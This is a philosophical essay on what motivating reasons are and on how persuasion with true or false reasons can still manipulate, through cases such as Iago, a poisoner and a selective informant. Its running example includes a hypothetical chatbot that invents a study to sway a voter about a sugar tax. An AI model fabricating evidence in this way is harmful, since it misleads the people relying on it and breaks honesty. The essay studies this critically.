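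Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, argue that "subjective" still covers two different things. Suppose that the petrol looks and smells like gin and tonic, and a barman serves it to someone who asked for one. Now suppose instead that it looks and smells like petrol and is standing in a mechanic's garage, but someone believes it is gin and tonic anyway. Both people believe the same thing, but only the first has good evidence for it. Fogal and Worsnip therefore distinguish three kinds of reasons, which support different choices:

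| Reasons relative to | Disguised petrol | Obvious petrol |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Don't drink | Don't drink |
| The person's evidence | Drink | Don't drink |
| The person's beliefs | Drink | Drink |

They think being reasonable most plausibly means responding to evidence-relative reasons. It is reasonable to drink the disguised petrol, because nobody could have known what it was, but not to drink the obvious petrol.

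They distinguish being reasonable from being coherent, which means having attitudes that fit together. In their example, Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but also that he himself can't fly. He is irrational in two ways, because he has no good evidence that he is Superman and because his beliefs are inconsistent. By the same standards, Othello may be coherent, since the murder fits his beliefs about his wife and his honour. But he was hardly reasonable, because his evidence was little more than Iago's word and a handkerchief.

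### Does acting rationally require a reason?

Comesaña and McGrath use rationality to argue against the fact view. In their version of Bernie's story, the host makes superb gin and tonics, but the bartender has forgotten the gin, so the glass contains only tonic. Bernie could instead have a bottle of good Belgian ale, which he likes almost as much as gin and tonic. He reaches for the glass, which seems just as rational as if it contained gin. Comesaña and McGrath hold that people act rationally only if they act for reasons they have that make the action reasonable. So Bernie must have such a reason, and the reason he acts on is the false proposition that the glass contains gin and tonic.

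Defenders of the fact view could instead point to a true reason, such as the fact that the drink looks like gin and tonic or that there is a slice of lemon on the rim. Comesaña and McGrath reply that Bernie isn't thinking about these facts when he reaches for the glass, and that they are weaker reasons than the glass's containing gin and tonic would be. Bernie also knows that the bottle contains good ale, and this reason might outweigh them. The fact view would then imply that the ale was the rational choice, even though choosing it would make no sense to Bernie. One could say that he was irrational but had a good excuse, though this is hard to believe, because he did what an ideally rational person would do in his position.

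Alvarez responds by rejecting the principle about rationality. On her view, someone can act rationally on an apparent reason as well as a real one, as long as it was reasonable for them to believe it. This seems to work. It also brings the two sides very close together, since they now agree about what moved Bernie and how rational he was. They still disagree about whether to call what moved him a reason.

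The two sides also disagree about emotions. Comesaña and McGrath imagine Bernie saying that he is glad the glasses contain gin and tonic. He is clearly glad about something, and he isn't nearly as glad that the drinks look like gin and tonic. They conclude that he can be glad that something is so when it isn't, and that this falsehood can then be a reason he has to be glad. Littlejohn suggests that someone who is angry because of a false belief is arguably not angry *that* the thing is so. Othello would then be angry because he believed that Desdemona was unfaithful, but not angry that she was. This avoids false reasons, but it leaves no natural answer to what he was angry about.

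### Do people have to know the facts that guide them?

Even when a belief is true, the person who holds it may not be acting in light of the fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, several philosophers, including Unger, Hornsby and John Hyman, think people have to know a fact to act in light of it. In Hyman's example, someone bets heavily on a horse because of a hunch that it will win. If it does win, the person was lucky and did not bet in light of the fact that it would win.

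The same seems true of some well-supported beliefs. Suppose someone sees a stopped clock showing five, believes that it is five, and leaves for an appointment. It happens to be five. The belief is true and justified, but the person doesn't *know* that it is five, and the time does not seem to have guided them. Othello's case would be similar if Desdemona had been having an affair that Iago knew nothing about. Iago's story would have been true by luck, and her infidelity still would not have guided Othello.

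Dustin Locke argues against the knowledge condition in *Knowledge, Explanation, and Motivating Reasons*. He uses a well-known example in which a man driving through countryside full of barn façades happens to look at the one real barn. Many philosophers think the man doesn't know that it is a barn, since he could easily have been looking at a façade. But Locke thinks that if the man drives towards it, the fact that it is a barn can still guide him. Instead of knowledge, Locke requires a suitable explanatory connection between the fact and what the person does.

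This condition also explains what goes wrong in the clock case. The time has nothing to do with why the clock shows five, but the driver sees a real barn. *Knowledgeably responding to reasons* defends Hornsby's version of the knowledge condition, partly by denying that barn cases prompt the intuition Locke relies on. If they do prompt it, Locke's condition seems better, because it handles the lucky bet and the clock as well as Hornsby's does.

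Neither condition rules out the proposition view. Both concern what it takes for a *fact* to guide someone, and Hornsby also thinks people can act for false reasons. She can say Othello acted for a reason even though no fact about Desdemona's infidelity guided him.

### Is the dispute only about words?

The disagreement may look like one about how to use the word "reason". In *The matter of motivating reasons*, Cunningham (2021) uses a test from the philosopher David Chalmers, banning the disputed word to see whether any disagreement remains. In Othello's case, everyone can agree that he believed Desdemona was unfaithful, that this belief helped cause the killing, that he thought her infidelity demanded her death, and that she was faithful. It is hard to say what they still disagree about.

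Fogal, in *Deflationary Pluralism about Motivating Reasons*, also thinks the three views are all partly right. In ordinary speech, a reason is roughly whatever answers a "why" question, and many kinds of things can do that. If someone asks why Rachel is going into law, we can say that it pays well or that she is doing it to make money. Either answer stands in for a larger body of information that actually explains her choice. If so, we shouldn't expect ordinary talk about reasons to reveal what kind of thing a reason is.

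Cunningham finds a more substantial issue in the arguments for the views, one about rationality rather than the word "reason". Defenders of the proposition view often argue that mistaken people can act rationally, and so must act for reasons. But one could say instead that mistaken people act rationally because their rational capacities are working properly. To resist this, Cunningham argues, defenders of the proposition view must hold that there are "subjective oughts", which depend only on what a person believes, and that acting rationally means responding to them.

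Cunningham thinks the claim is false. Cassidy intends to meet an acquaintance for dinner because she promised to. She is aware of an obligation that comes from the promise, but not of a second one that comes from what she believes, whether or not it is true. Something about her motives would be perverse if she were responding to both. The objection assumes that whatever makes an action rational must appear that way to the person acting. Even if so, it seems enough that the promise appears to Cassidy as a reason to go. She doesn't need to classify it as a subjective reason, though we may do so when we judge whether she is rational.

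The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests another way to make the dispute substantive, by asking which role is central to being a reason. If the central role is favouring an action, Othello had no reason, since an infidelity that never happened can't favour anything. If it is explaining an action, the false proposition that Desdemona was unfaithful can't be his reason, but the fact that he believed it can. If it is serving as a premise in reasoning, the false proposition can be his reason, because people often reason from falsehoods.

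Alvarez wants a single notion of a reason to cover both what favours an action and what motivates it, so she doesn't count falsehoods as reasons. She compares a false reason to a fake Chagall, which isn't a Chagall at all. Similarly, if the police arrest a man because they believe he was seen near the scene of a crime, but it was really another man, they turn out to have no evidence against him. Those who take premises to be central can reply that an argument with a false premise is still an argument, and that we need to know its premises to follow how someone was thinking. For example, Othello reasoned from Desdemona's supposed infidelity just as he would have if she had been unfaithful.

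But even as a premise, the infidelity mattered to him only because he thought it had happened. Once he learned that it hadn't, he would no longer have offered it as a reason. The proposition view can explain this, since people reason from what they take to be true. Alvarez can explain it too, by saying that he had stopped mistaking the infidelity for a reason.

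## What a persuader gives under each view

Iago led Othello to mistake a falsehood for a reason. The three views differ on what the persuader gives and what the listener receives, both here and in persuasion generally.

On the fact view, an adviser who tells the Chancellor that a sugar tax will reduce child obesity only makes a fact known to her. Enoch calls this purely epistemic reason-giving. The adviser still has the reason afterwards, unlike someone who gives away a book. Similarly, a friend who warns John about the time bomb in his building turns a reason that exists into one that he has. If there is no bomb, the friend has no such fact to make known.

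On the proposition view, the adviser offers the Chancellor a premise. Of the three views, this one comes closest to treating persuasion as handing something over, because both people end up with the same proposition. The premise doesn't have to be true, but the Chancellor has to accept it. If she rejects it because she thinks the adviser is a fool, she gains no reason.

On the mental-state view, giving someone a reason means causing them to have one, because the adviser's own belief can't be transferred. Turri says we share mental states by "expressing or depicting" them. If the conversation goes well, the Chancellor forms her own belief with the same content as the adviser's.

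This view may count too many things as giving reasons, since there are many ways to cause a belief. Suppose an atheist had deliberately struck the blow to the head that changed Nevil's mind about suffering and God. The atheist would have caused one of Nevil's reasons but would not have given it to him. A defender of the view therefore has to add that the persuader must cause the belief by communicating.

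Turri's remark about expressing states suggests a stricter rule, that people can share only the states they are in. A liar doesn't believe what she says, so under this rule she wouldn't give anyone a reason by lying. But the rule would also exclude a press officer who reads out an accurate forecast that he thinks is wrong, and he does seem to give the reporters a reason.

### The reason given and the reason acted on

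The choice of view affects the second and third conditions of the four-condition account. The second requires the persuader to give the listener normative reasons for the attitude. The third requires the listener to adopt the attitude on the basis of recognising those reasons, so it concerns what motivates the listener. Mitchell et al. use "reason" for a fact in both conditions, but one could instead take normative reasons to be facts and motivating reasons to be mental states.

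Turri's theory covers only the reasons on which people base their beliefs, so one could accept it and still hold that persuaders give facts while listeners base their beliefs on mental states. On this account, liars don't give the reasons they claim to give, whatever their listeners base their beliefs on. So the dispute about motivating reasons can't settle whether a lie can be rational persuasion, which depends on what the second condition requires the persuader to give.

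The mixed account implies that the reason given and the reason acted on are never the same thing. The third condition seems compatible with this, since recognising a reason happens in the listener's mind. Mantel thinks it is enough for a motivating reason to represent the normative one, and has since argued that motivating reasons are more finely divided than facts. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that some tablets contain paracetamol, and an American nurse says that they contain acetaminophen, another name for the same drug. A patient who doesn't know this might believe the nurse and doubt the doctor. Both remarks report the same fact, and together they provide only one reason not to take the tablets with another paracetamol product. But they express different thoughts, and either could move the patient without the other.

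Someone who thinks the reasons must be identical could reasonably reply that the patient responds to one fact under two descriptions, much as people can see one mountain from two sides. Persuasion doesn't seem to depend on who is right.

Persuasion does require the right connection between the persuader and the listener's reason. Suppose the Chancellor ignores her adviser, reads about the same forecast in the evening paper, and is convinced. On the fact view, she acts on the same reason the adviser gave her, but the adviser hasn't persuaded her, so it isn't enough for the two reasons to be identical. The first condition excludes this case because the adviser didn't bring about her change of mind.

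A fact does not guide the voter just because the voter's belief matches it. Suppose the chatbot invents a study and, by coincidence, a study exactly like it exists. The voter's belief matches a fact, but that fact has nothing to do with why the chatbot mentioned a study. The voter is like someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock. The real study did not guide the voter under either Hornsby's condition or Locke's.

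The word "recognising" also favours the fact view, because people can recognise only what is there. For example, nobody can recognise that a glass contains water if it contains poison instead. On the other two views, the third condition would have to be that the listener *treats* what the persuader offers as a reason.

### Five cases

Mitchell et al. give a short example of a lie. If you get someone to intend to drink a glass of deadly poison by telling them that it is just water, you haven't given them a reason to drink it. We can compare this with four other cases:

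- The adviser truthfully tells the Chancellor that the tax will reduce child obesity.
- A doctor in the 1950s tells a patient that stress is causing his stomach ulcer, as many doctors then believed, and he decides to find a quieter job. In fact, the cause is a bacterium.
- The chatbot cites a study that nobody carried out.
- A campaigner truthfully tells a superstitious voter that the tax starts on Friday the thirteenth, and the voter concludes that it will fail.

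The table shows whether the persuader gives a reason in each case. Each column applies one of the three views to both the reason given and the reason acted on. The answers are inferences from the views, not statements by their defenders, except for the fact view's answer about the poison, which Mitchell et al. reach themselves.

| Case | Fact view | Mental-state view | Proposition view |
|---|---|---|---|
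| True and relevant fact (the tax) | Yes, a fact | Yes, a belief | Yes, a true premise |
| Honest mistake (the ulcer) | No | Yes, a false belief | Yes, a false premise |
| Lie (the poison) | No | Yes, a false belief | Yes, a false premise |
| Invented study (the chatbot) | Not the study's finding | Yes, a false belief | Yes, a false premise |
| True but irrelevant fact (the date) | No | Yes, but a bad one | No, if a premise must be one that would count if true |

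The fact view is most attractive in the poison case. Nothing about the glass favours drinking from it, so there is no reason to drink that the poisoner could give her victim. On the proposition view, she does give him a reason, namely that the glass contains water. Schroeder's distinction between two senses of "reason" makes this less terrible than it sounds. The victim has a subjective reason, which makes drinking rational, but there is no objective reason to drink. The drawback is that "she gave him a reason to drink it" then does not imply that anything favoured drinking it.

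The fact view looks worse in the case of the ulcer. The doctor explained the matter as well as her colleagues could have, and the patient thought it over and acted sensibly. Yet on the fact view she did not give him the reason she thought she was giving, and nobody could have discovered this until research was done decades later. Defenders of the view can soften this verdict by saying that the doctor was reasonable and blameless, and that she may have given the patient other reasons that were facts, such as that he felt worse after difficult weeks at work. They can also point out that the four conditions may not be necessary. But if they use that reply for the doctor, they need another ground for denying that the poisoner rationally persuades her victim.

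None of the views distinguishes an honest mistake from a lie. The doctor and the poisoner both say something false that would count in favour of the listener's decision if it were true. They differ in what they believe and intend, which a theory of what reasons are doesn't cover.

The superstitious voter is the hardest case for the mental-state view. The voter's belief about the date is a bad reason to expect the tax to fail, but Turri counts bad reasons as reasons. If bad reasons satisfy the second condition, the condition rules out very little that a persuader could do with a statement. The obvious fix is to require good reasons, which Turri suggests could be mental states that reliably indicate that a belief is true. The voter's belief about the date doesn't reliably indicate that the tax will fail, so the campaigner would no longer meet the condition.

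But the poisoner might still pass. When someone hears a trusted acquaintance say that a glass contains water, it nearly always does. The victim's experience of hearing this is therefore of a reliable type, and seems to be a good reason to believe that the glass contains water. Turri also considers a stricter standard, which requires the person to be aware that the state is reliable, but the victim could meet that too. With this repair, the mental-state view leads to roughly the same conclusions as the proposition view.

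### "The assistant told me so"

Even on the fact view, the fact that the chatbot reported a study may give the voter some reason to change their mind. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, calls it uncontroversial that being told something can give the hearer a reason to believe it, but how it does so is disputed. On one view, which Schmitt calls evidentialism (distinct from the view about incentives), the statement works as evidence. In the simplest version, the hearer infers that something is true from the fact that someone said it and from grounds for thinking that such statements are a good sign of the truth.

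The voter's numbers show how strong this evidence seemed. Confidence that a study had found a fall in obesity rose from 0.2 to 0.9, or from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 9 to 1. Dividing the new odds by the old ones gives

$$\frac{9/1}{1/4} = 36$$

So the voter treated the chatbot's statement as 36 times as likely if there was such a finding as if there wasn't. A voter who knew that chatbots sometimes invent studies might use a ratio of only 4. The odds that the finding existed would then rise to 1 to 1, and confidence that the tax would work would rise from 0.40 to 0.55 instead of 0.75. If the chatbot were just as likely to cite a study whether or not one existed, confidence should stay at 0.40.

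This kind of reason is easy to lose. Suppose the voter checks and learns that nobody has found a fall in obesity. The voter's confidence that the tax will work should then drop to 0.30, the level the voter thought right without such a finding. The chatbot still made the statement, but the statement was evidence about whether the tax would work only because it suggested that there was a finding, so it has no weight once the voter knows that there wasn't one.

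Enoch's idea of triggering explains how speaking might create a reason. The voter may already have a reason to give some credence to reports from reliable sources, and the chatbot's statement makes that reason apply to the sugar tax.

Evidence from testimony is also a problem for the fact view's verdict on the poisoner. If the victim has good grounds to trust her, the fact that she said the glass contains water is evidence that it does. She created this evidence by speaking, but the meteorologist who announced rain did the same, and Mitchell et al. don't object to that. By the same reasoning, the poisoner gives her victim a real reason to believe that the glass contains water.

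Requiring persuaders to state their reasons explicitly doesn't solve this problem. The poisoner says "It's water", not "I say it's water", so she doesn't state the fact that is her audience's evidence. But the meteorologist doesn't state her audience's evidence either. She says that it will rain, and their evidence is that an expert said so.

A better reply distinguishes the belief from the intention. The poisoner gives her victim a reason to *believe* that the glass contains water. But the victim wants to drink because it is water, not because someone said it was. So the poisoner still gives no reason for the intention to drink, and that is the reason Mitchell et al. deny she gives in their example. One problem with this reply is that it seems to allow that she rationally persuaded the victim of a falsehood by lying, which the fact view seemed to exclude. Another is that Kearns and Star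 can't use it, because they think that evidence that one ought to do something is a reason to do it. On their account, her statement may well be a reason to drink, though the poison is a far stronger reason not to.

In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) offers a different account of testimony. He thinks we can give someone a reason to believe something either by influencing the evidence available to them or by inviting their trust. Suppose a man looks as if he needs to know the time, and a woman tells him that it is noon. He slights her if he thinks she has given him no reason to believe it, but he wouldn't slight her by thinking this if he had merely overheard her telling somebody else. Hinchman explains the difference by saying that she invited only the person she was addressing to trust her.

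On this account, a speaker who tells a hearer something intends him to gain access to an entitlement to believe it by recognising that very intention. The entitlement is only prima facie, so other information can defeat it, and the hearer doesn't acquire it unless he trusts the speaker. Requests work similarly in *Giving Practical Reasons*, where the speaker's complex intentions are part of what gives the hearer a reason. The speaker also takes on some responsibility. If someone challenges the hearer's new belief, the hearer can demand that the speaker support it, and can complain that she misled him if she can't.

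People can avoid this responsibility. In one of Hinchman's examples, a speaker says that philosophers discussed the liar paradox long before St Paul, then adds "don't take my word for it" and names an ancient source. The speaker still asserts the claim but no longer asks for trust. A chatbot's citation looks similar, because it directs the voter to evidence that doesn't depend on the chatbot's word. But if the chatbot invented the study, the voter has only the chatbot's word to rely on.

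Hinchman's account also suggests that the poisoner invites her victim's trust and then betrays it. The betrayal explains why her lie is worse than the doctor's mistake, which none of the three views of reasons explains. But it concerns how she treats the victim and doesn't settle whether the reason she seems to offer is a real one.

### Deceptive rational persuasion

Writers on AI have noticed a version of this problem. El-Sayed, Brown, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, describe rational persuasion as influencing people by appealing to their rational faculties, including by providing reasons. They then consider the objection that this allows "deceptive rational persuasion", in which someone provides false reasons, as when someone says "Let's go to the beach, the weather is nice" when it isn't.

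They answer that this isn't obviously rational persuasion, because the listener's rational faculties may be engaged while the listener deliberates on the basis of merely apparent reasons. This answer relies on something like the fact view. On the proposition view, the listener does deliberate on the basis of a reason, that the weather is nice. On the mental-state view, the reason is the listener's belief about the weather. Someone who holds either of these two views needs a different answer to the objection.

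The answer excludes honest mistakes as well as deception. If the speaker had misread the forecast instead of lying about it, the listener would still deliberate from the same apparent reason. The answer therefore excludes both the poisoner and the doctor with her theory of ulcers.

One alternative is to require truth, or something close to it, in the definition. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defines rationally persuasive AI outputs as ones that are likely to convince people by giving them "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". It treats deception as a form of manipulation. Friday the thirteenth doesn't count as a relevant fact, and an invented study is neither a fact nor trustworthy evidence. The doctor's case is less clear, because a respected textbook might be trustworthy evidence even if it turned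 out to be wrong. If so, the definition is more lenient than the fact view about some honest mistakes.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) emphasises openness instead. It describes rational persuasion as transparent argument that the public can question, and manipulation as hidden persuasion that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. An invented citation passes part of this test, since anyone can look for the study and find that it doesn't exist. A lie is less transparent, because the liar hides what she believes. But a claim can be false even when people are free to check it.

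Another possibility is to require honesty, meaning that the persuader must believe what she says. This allows the doctor's mistake and excludes the poisoner's lie, which fits the idea that rational persuasion is a respectful way to influence people. Honesty also differs from truth when a liar says something true by accident, as when the poisoner mixes up the glasses and says "It's water" about a glass that does contain water. She is as dishonest as before, but the four-condition account already excludes this case on the fact view, because she thinks there is no reason to give her victim and so doesn't intend to give one.

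Nothing in the mental-state and proposition views' accounts of reasons explains why rational persuaders must be honest, so one could object that adding an honesty condition is ad hoc. But the four-condition account already contains a similar rule. Mitchell et al. exclude threats because the persuader creates the practical reason, not because the victim's reason is the wrong sort of thing. If they can restrict how persuaders supply reasons in order to exclude threats, defenders of the other two views can do so to exclude lies. The fact view probably needs an honesty condition too if the poisoner's statement can be evidence.

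Honesty is harder to apply to the chatbot. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that language models are liable to make plausible but false assertions, and that it isn't obvious that AI assistants can literally intend to cause false beliefs. The invented study may therefore be neither a lie nor an honest mistake. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* mentions that one could define AI deception to include any false output, whatever the system believes or intends. But then a chatbot that repeated an error from a good textbook would be deceiving people, although a teacher who did the same would not. A truth condition is easier to apply to chatbots, because we can check whether the study exists without first deciding whether the chatbot believes it does.

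## How true reasons can still manipulate

Requiring persuaders to say only true things would rule out the invented study, but people can also mislead each other with facts. Mitchell et al. give the example of Charles, who wants to know whether the shop round the corner is open. Daphne has just walked past and seen that it is closed, which is unusual for the time of day. For her own purposes, she wants Charles to think it is open, but she doesn't want to lie. So she tells him, truthfully, that it is a weekday, that the opening hours on the sign in the window include the present time, and that none of the regular customers he has talked to today mentioned a closure. Charles concludes that the shop is open, although Daphne never said so.

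Daphne seems to meet all four conditions for rational persuasion. She gets Charles to adopt a belief by stating facts that count in its favour, he adopts it because he recognises those facts, and she intends all of this. The belief is false, but facts sometimes count in favour of a false belief, as when an innocent man's fingerprints are on a murder weapon.

All three views of what reasons are imply that Daphne gives Charles reasons, though they differ about lies. She makes facts known to him, causes him to have true beliefs that support the conclusion, and offers him true premises. If something is wrong with what she does, we have to look for it in what she leaves out and why.

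### What the missing fact does

Suppose Charles starts with even odds that the shop is open. Let the likelihood ratios be 2 for its being a weekday, 3 for the hours on the sign and 1.5 for the customers' not mentioning a closure, and suppose for simplicity that the three facts are independent of each other once we know whether the shop is open. By Bayes' rule, his odds become

$$\frac{1}{1} \times 2 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 9$$

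or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90 per cent. Now add what Daphne saw. If the sight of a dark shop is a hundred times as likely when the shop is closed as when it is open, the likelihood ratio is 1/100, and the odds become

$$9 \times \frac{1}{100} = 0.09$$

which is a probability of about 8 per cent.

Charles was right to be 90 per cent confident given the three facts, and an honest informant who knew only those facts would have left him equally confident. The facts are also genuine reasons, even for someone who knows what Daphne saw. Her observation alone would lower the probability from 50 to about 1 per cent, and adding the three facts would raise it to 8 per cent. They are pro tanto reasons that a much stronger reason outweighs. Joshi points out in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* that what it is rational to believe depends on one's total evidence, and that pieces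 of evidence can interact in complex ways. So learning something true can make someone's beliefs less accurate.

Charles does rely on one false assumption, that Daphne isn't holding back anything important. People normally assume this about each other. If he knew she had just walked past the shop, he might wonder why she was talking about weekdays, since someone who had seen it open would say so.

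A persuader can also mislead people with a large amount of weak evidence. Mitchell et al. describe someone who wants others to doubt that humans are changing the climate and who uses only evidence to convince them. This person searches the internet and finds a few well-qualified scientists who are sceptical, some favourable measurements, and records of how the climate changed before humans existed. Suppose a reader who is 50 per cent confident that the sceptic is right sees ten independent items like these, each 1.2 times as likely if the sceptic is right as if the sceptic is wrong. Since 1.2 to the power of 10 is about 6.2, the reader's confidence rises to about 86 per cent.

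A reader who knew how the sceptic had chosen the items should react differently. If a determined search would turn up ten such items whether or not humans were changing the climate, then finding them is almost no evidence either way. The items are true, and each would be some evidence if the reader had come across it by chance, but the sceptic shows only the favourable ones.

Mitchell et al. cite an experiment by van der Linden and colleagues (2017) that suggests weak evidence can do harm even when people also see the strong evidence. Participants who read about a petition disputing human-caused climate change, with 31,000 signatures supposedly from scientists, lowered their estimates of how many scientists accept that humans are causing it. When people also read that 97 per cent of climate experts accept this, the two messages cancelled out, leaving no significant net change in their estimates.

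### Five things that can make influence wrong

To show that rational persuasion can be wrong, Mitchell et al. start from the usual explanations of why coercion, manipulation and deception are wrong. They assume that influence is pro tanto wrong if it has any of these features:

- It interferes with the target's autonomy, meaning their ability to decide for themselves.
- It induces the target to make a mistake.
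- It treats the target as less than a moral or rational equal.
- It harms the target.
- The influencer lacks the standing to influence the target in that way.

They don't claim the list is complete. Daphne clearly induces a mistake. She may also interfere with Charles's autonomy, if acting autonomously requires a fairly accurate picture of one's situation, and she harms him slightly if he walks to the shop for nothing.

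The second and third features also apply to a politician in an example by the philosopher Claudia Mills. In a working-class district, he talks about jobs and doesn't tell the conservative voters there that he supports gay rights. He mentions that support only to a gay and lesbian lobbying group, where he leaves out his plan to cut government funding for AIDS research. He mentions the cuts only to a group that campaigns against the deficit.

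Mills finds this acceptable, because no politician can cover every issue at every event. Mitchell et al. reply that this politician doesn't choose his topics by what matters most to each audience. The lobbying group may care as much about medical research as about gay rights, but he avoids medical research because discussing it would lose him votes. If the group expects him to raise whatever is most relevant to it, his silence suggests that he has no important plans for medical research. He therefore misleads his audiences, and arguably uses them as tools for getting elected.

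Online, a campaign can also start with a message and select the people most likely to respond to it. The effects so far seem modest. Mitchell et al. cite a study by Haenschen (2023) of targeted Facebook ads before the 2018 midterm elections in Texas. Overall, the ads hardly affected turnout, but those about abortion raised it by 1.86 percentage points among women in competitive districts.

The last feature, standing, has little to do with missing facts. Bertha has just found out that she is pregnant and doesn't know whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance with a firm opinion and good reasons for it, explains those reasons to Bertha without being asked. Mitchell et al. think Alice may act wrongly even if everything she says is true and relevant. She doesn't know Bertha well enough to advise her on something so personal, and Bertha has barely had time to think.

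Mitchell et al. draw on Tsai (2014). *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of their ability to recognise or weigh the reasons that bear on their own good, conveys that distrust, and intervenes in something that is theirs to decide. Advice given too early suggests that Bertha couldn't have worked things out for herself. Mitchell et al. think that advice can be even more disrespectful after she has decided, because it suggests that she has chosen badly.

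Others accept that rational persuasion can be disrespectful but explain the wrong differently. According to *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, such persuasion is wrong when it goes against the person's will. This explains why Alice could speak freely if Bertha asked for her opinion, even if Alice doubted Bertha's judgement. This account is less helpful if Bertha has no view about whether she wants advice. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is *epistemically* paternalistic, meaning roughly that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of what they will come to know or understand.

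Alice also has a partial defence. Galley regards persuading people as an essential way of recognising their rational agency. If Galley is right, Alice could also insult Bertha by keeping quiet because she doubts that Bertha can follow an argument.

Alice doesn't seem to be manipulating Bertha. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a similar case, in which someone keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has the right to decide for themselves and has made clear that the arguments are unwelcome. This seems excessive but not manipulative. So rational persuasion can be wrong without being manipulative, and we need a separate argument to show that Daphne manipulates Charles.

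### Is Daphne manipulating Charles?

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Daphne is a useful test case because she doesn't lie, apply pressure or exploit a bias, the methods people usually associate with manipulation.

Daphne's case is simplest to judge if manipulating people means trying to induce mistakes in them. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Daphne manipulates Charles on this definition because she tries to give him a false belief.

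Supporters of this approach disagree about what counts as a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle's early account goes by what the influencer regards as faulty, while others require the belief to be faulty in fact. Suppose the owner opened the shop just after Daphne walked past, so that Charles's belief is now true, although Daphne still thinks it is false. Noggle's version seems better here, because Daphne treats Charles exactly as before, and it would be odd if the owner's arrival meant that she hadn't manipulated him.

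Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, objects that manipulators don't have to be trying to get people to make mistakes. In one of Gorin's examples, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and true claims you can easily check. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If you found his diary a year later, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you, even though everything he told you was true and you had good reason to believe it.

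Gorin's other example is Green, a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming. She knows she can't win on that issue, so she adopts whichever other policies are most popular and argues for them persuasively. If these policies are the right ones, the people who vote for her because of them have good reasons to do so, but Green still seems to have manipulated them.

Gorin thinks this happens because manipulators care whether a reason will work, not whether it justifies anything. Good reasons sometimes work best, so manipulators sometimes use them. In a later definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, Gorin describes manipulation as a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Green's influence fails to track reasons because Green would have argued for other policies, however bad, if they had been more popular. Daphne's fails more obviously, because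 she knows that the evidence as a whole supports the opposite conclusion.

The encyclopedia objects that there are several notions of a reason and that we need to know which kinds of reasons a manipulator fails to track. In Daphne's case, Charles believes exactly what his evidence supports, so if we consider only what Fogal and Worsnip call evidence-relative reasons, she has not led him astray. Gorin's account counts her as a manipulator only if the relevant reasons depend on the facts, or at least on the evidence that Daphne has.

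On another popular account, manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whom the encyclopedia quotes, say that manipulators influence people in ways that they aren't aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". Charles knows that Daphne is giving him reasons, and he may even realise that she wants to convince him, but he can't see that she has selected the reasons to mislead him. He could find out that the shop is closed by walking round the corner, but that wouldn't show him that Daphne knew. So she probably counts as a manipulator if the selection is part of the influence. She counts more clearly on Radim Belohrad's version, which requires only that the manipulator's real intentions differ from the ones she projects. Nagging and peer pressure are a problem for both versions, because people often call them manipulative even though they aren't hidden.

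### Anna, who believes what she argues for

Daphne is easy to criticise because she is trying to deceive. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) considers a more sympathetic persuader. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make him doubt her position. She thinks he would be wrong to doubt it because of them, so she doesn't mention them.

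Breakey calls this rational manipulation and defines it with five conditions. The persuader wants to convince a listener of a thesis, and she sincerely believes it is true and justified. She knows of true information that he might take as important evidence against the thesis, and she deliberately leaves it out because she fears it would mislead him. He has no compelling reason to expect her to do this. Daphne doesn't meet the second condition, sincere belief, because she knows the shop is closed. This doesn't excuse her. Breakey says that arguments outside the definition can still be wrong to make, and Daphne is misleading someone in a more straightforward way.

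Noggle's early account has trouble counting Anna as a manipulator, because she is trying to give Bob a belief that she considers true. Gorin raises the same problem about people who manipulate someone for that person's own good. Noggle could reply that Anna also gives Bob a false impression of how complete her case is. But she may not care what he thinks about that, as long as he agrees with her about abortion.

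Breakey thinks Anna wrongs Bob, partly because he hasn't agreed to a discussion in which she filters the evidence. People who argue for something usually present themselves as frank and well informed, which makes them more convincing. Anna's method wouldn't work if Bob knew about it, so it fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test". She also takes over a judgement that was his to make. His new belief is fragile, because he may hear the missing facts from someone else and then trust her less. If Anna is wrong, she has also lost a chance to find out.

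The best defence of Anna is that it is important for people to believe the truth. The philosopher Stephen John argues this way about climate science. He thinks many people have a false, idealised picture of how scientists work, so openness about normal scientific practice can make them doubt things that are true. He concludes that scientists sometimes have good reason to hide how they work. Breakey replies that this treats people's beliefs as instruments, and that good consequences could justify it only in rare cases where the stakes are very high. John's proposal is also risky in practice, because scientists who hide things to protect people's trust will lose much of it if anyone finds out.

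### Can rational persuasion be manipulation?

Philosophers often contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, as if nothing could be both. If they are right and Daphne manipulates Charles, she can't have rationally persuaded him, so the four conditions are not sufficient for rational persuasion. Alternatively, someone can do both at once. Gorin and Breakey think people can manipulate each other with good arguments, which suggests that the two categories overlap.

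One could resist Gorin's examples by distinguishing the attitudes involved. The man who plans to lie rationally persuades you of the conclusions of his sound arguments, but he manipulates you into trusting him, which he never argues you should do. Similarly, Green rationally persuades voters that her policies are good but manipulates them into electing someone whose main purpose they don't know. On this description, the same speech can both rationally persuade and manipulate, but no single attitude results from both.

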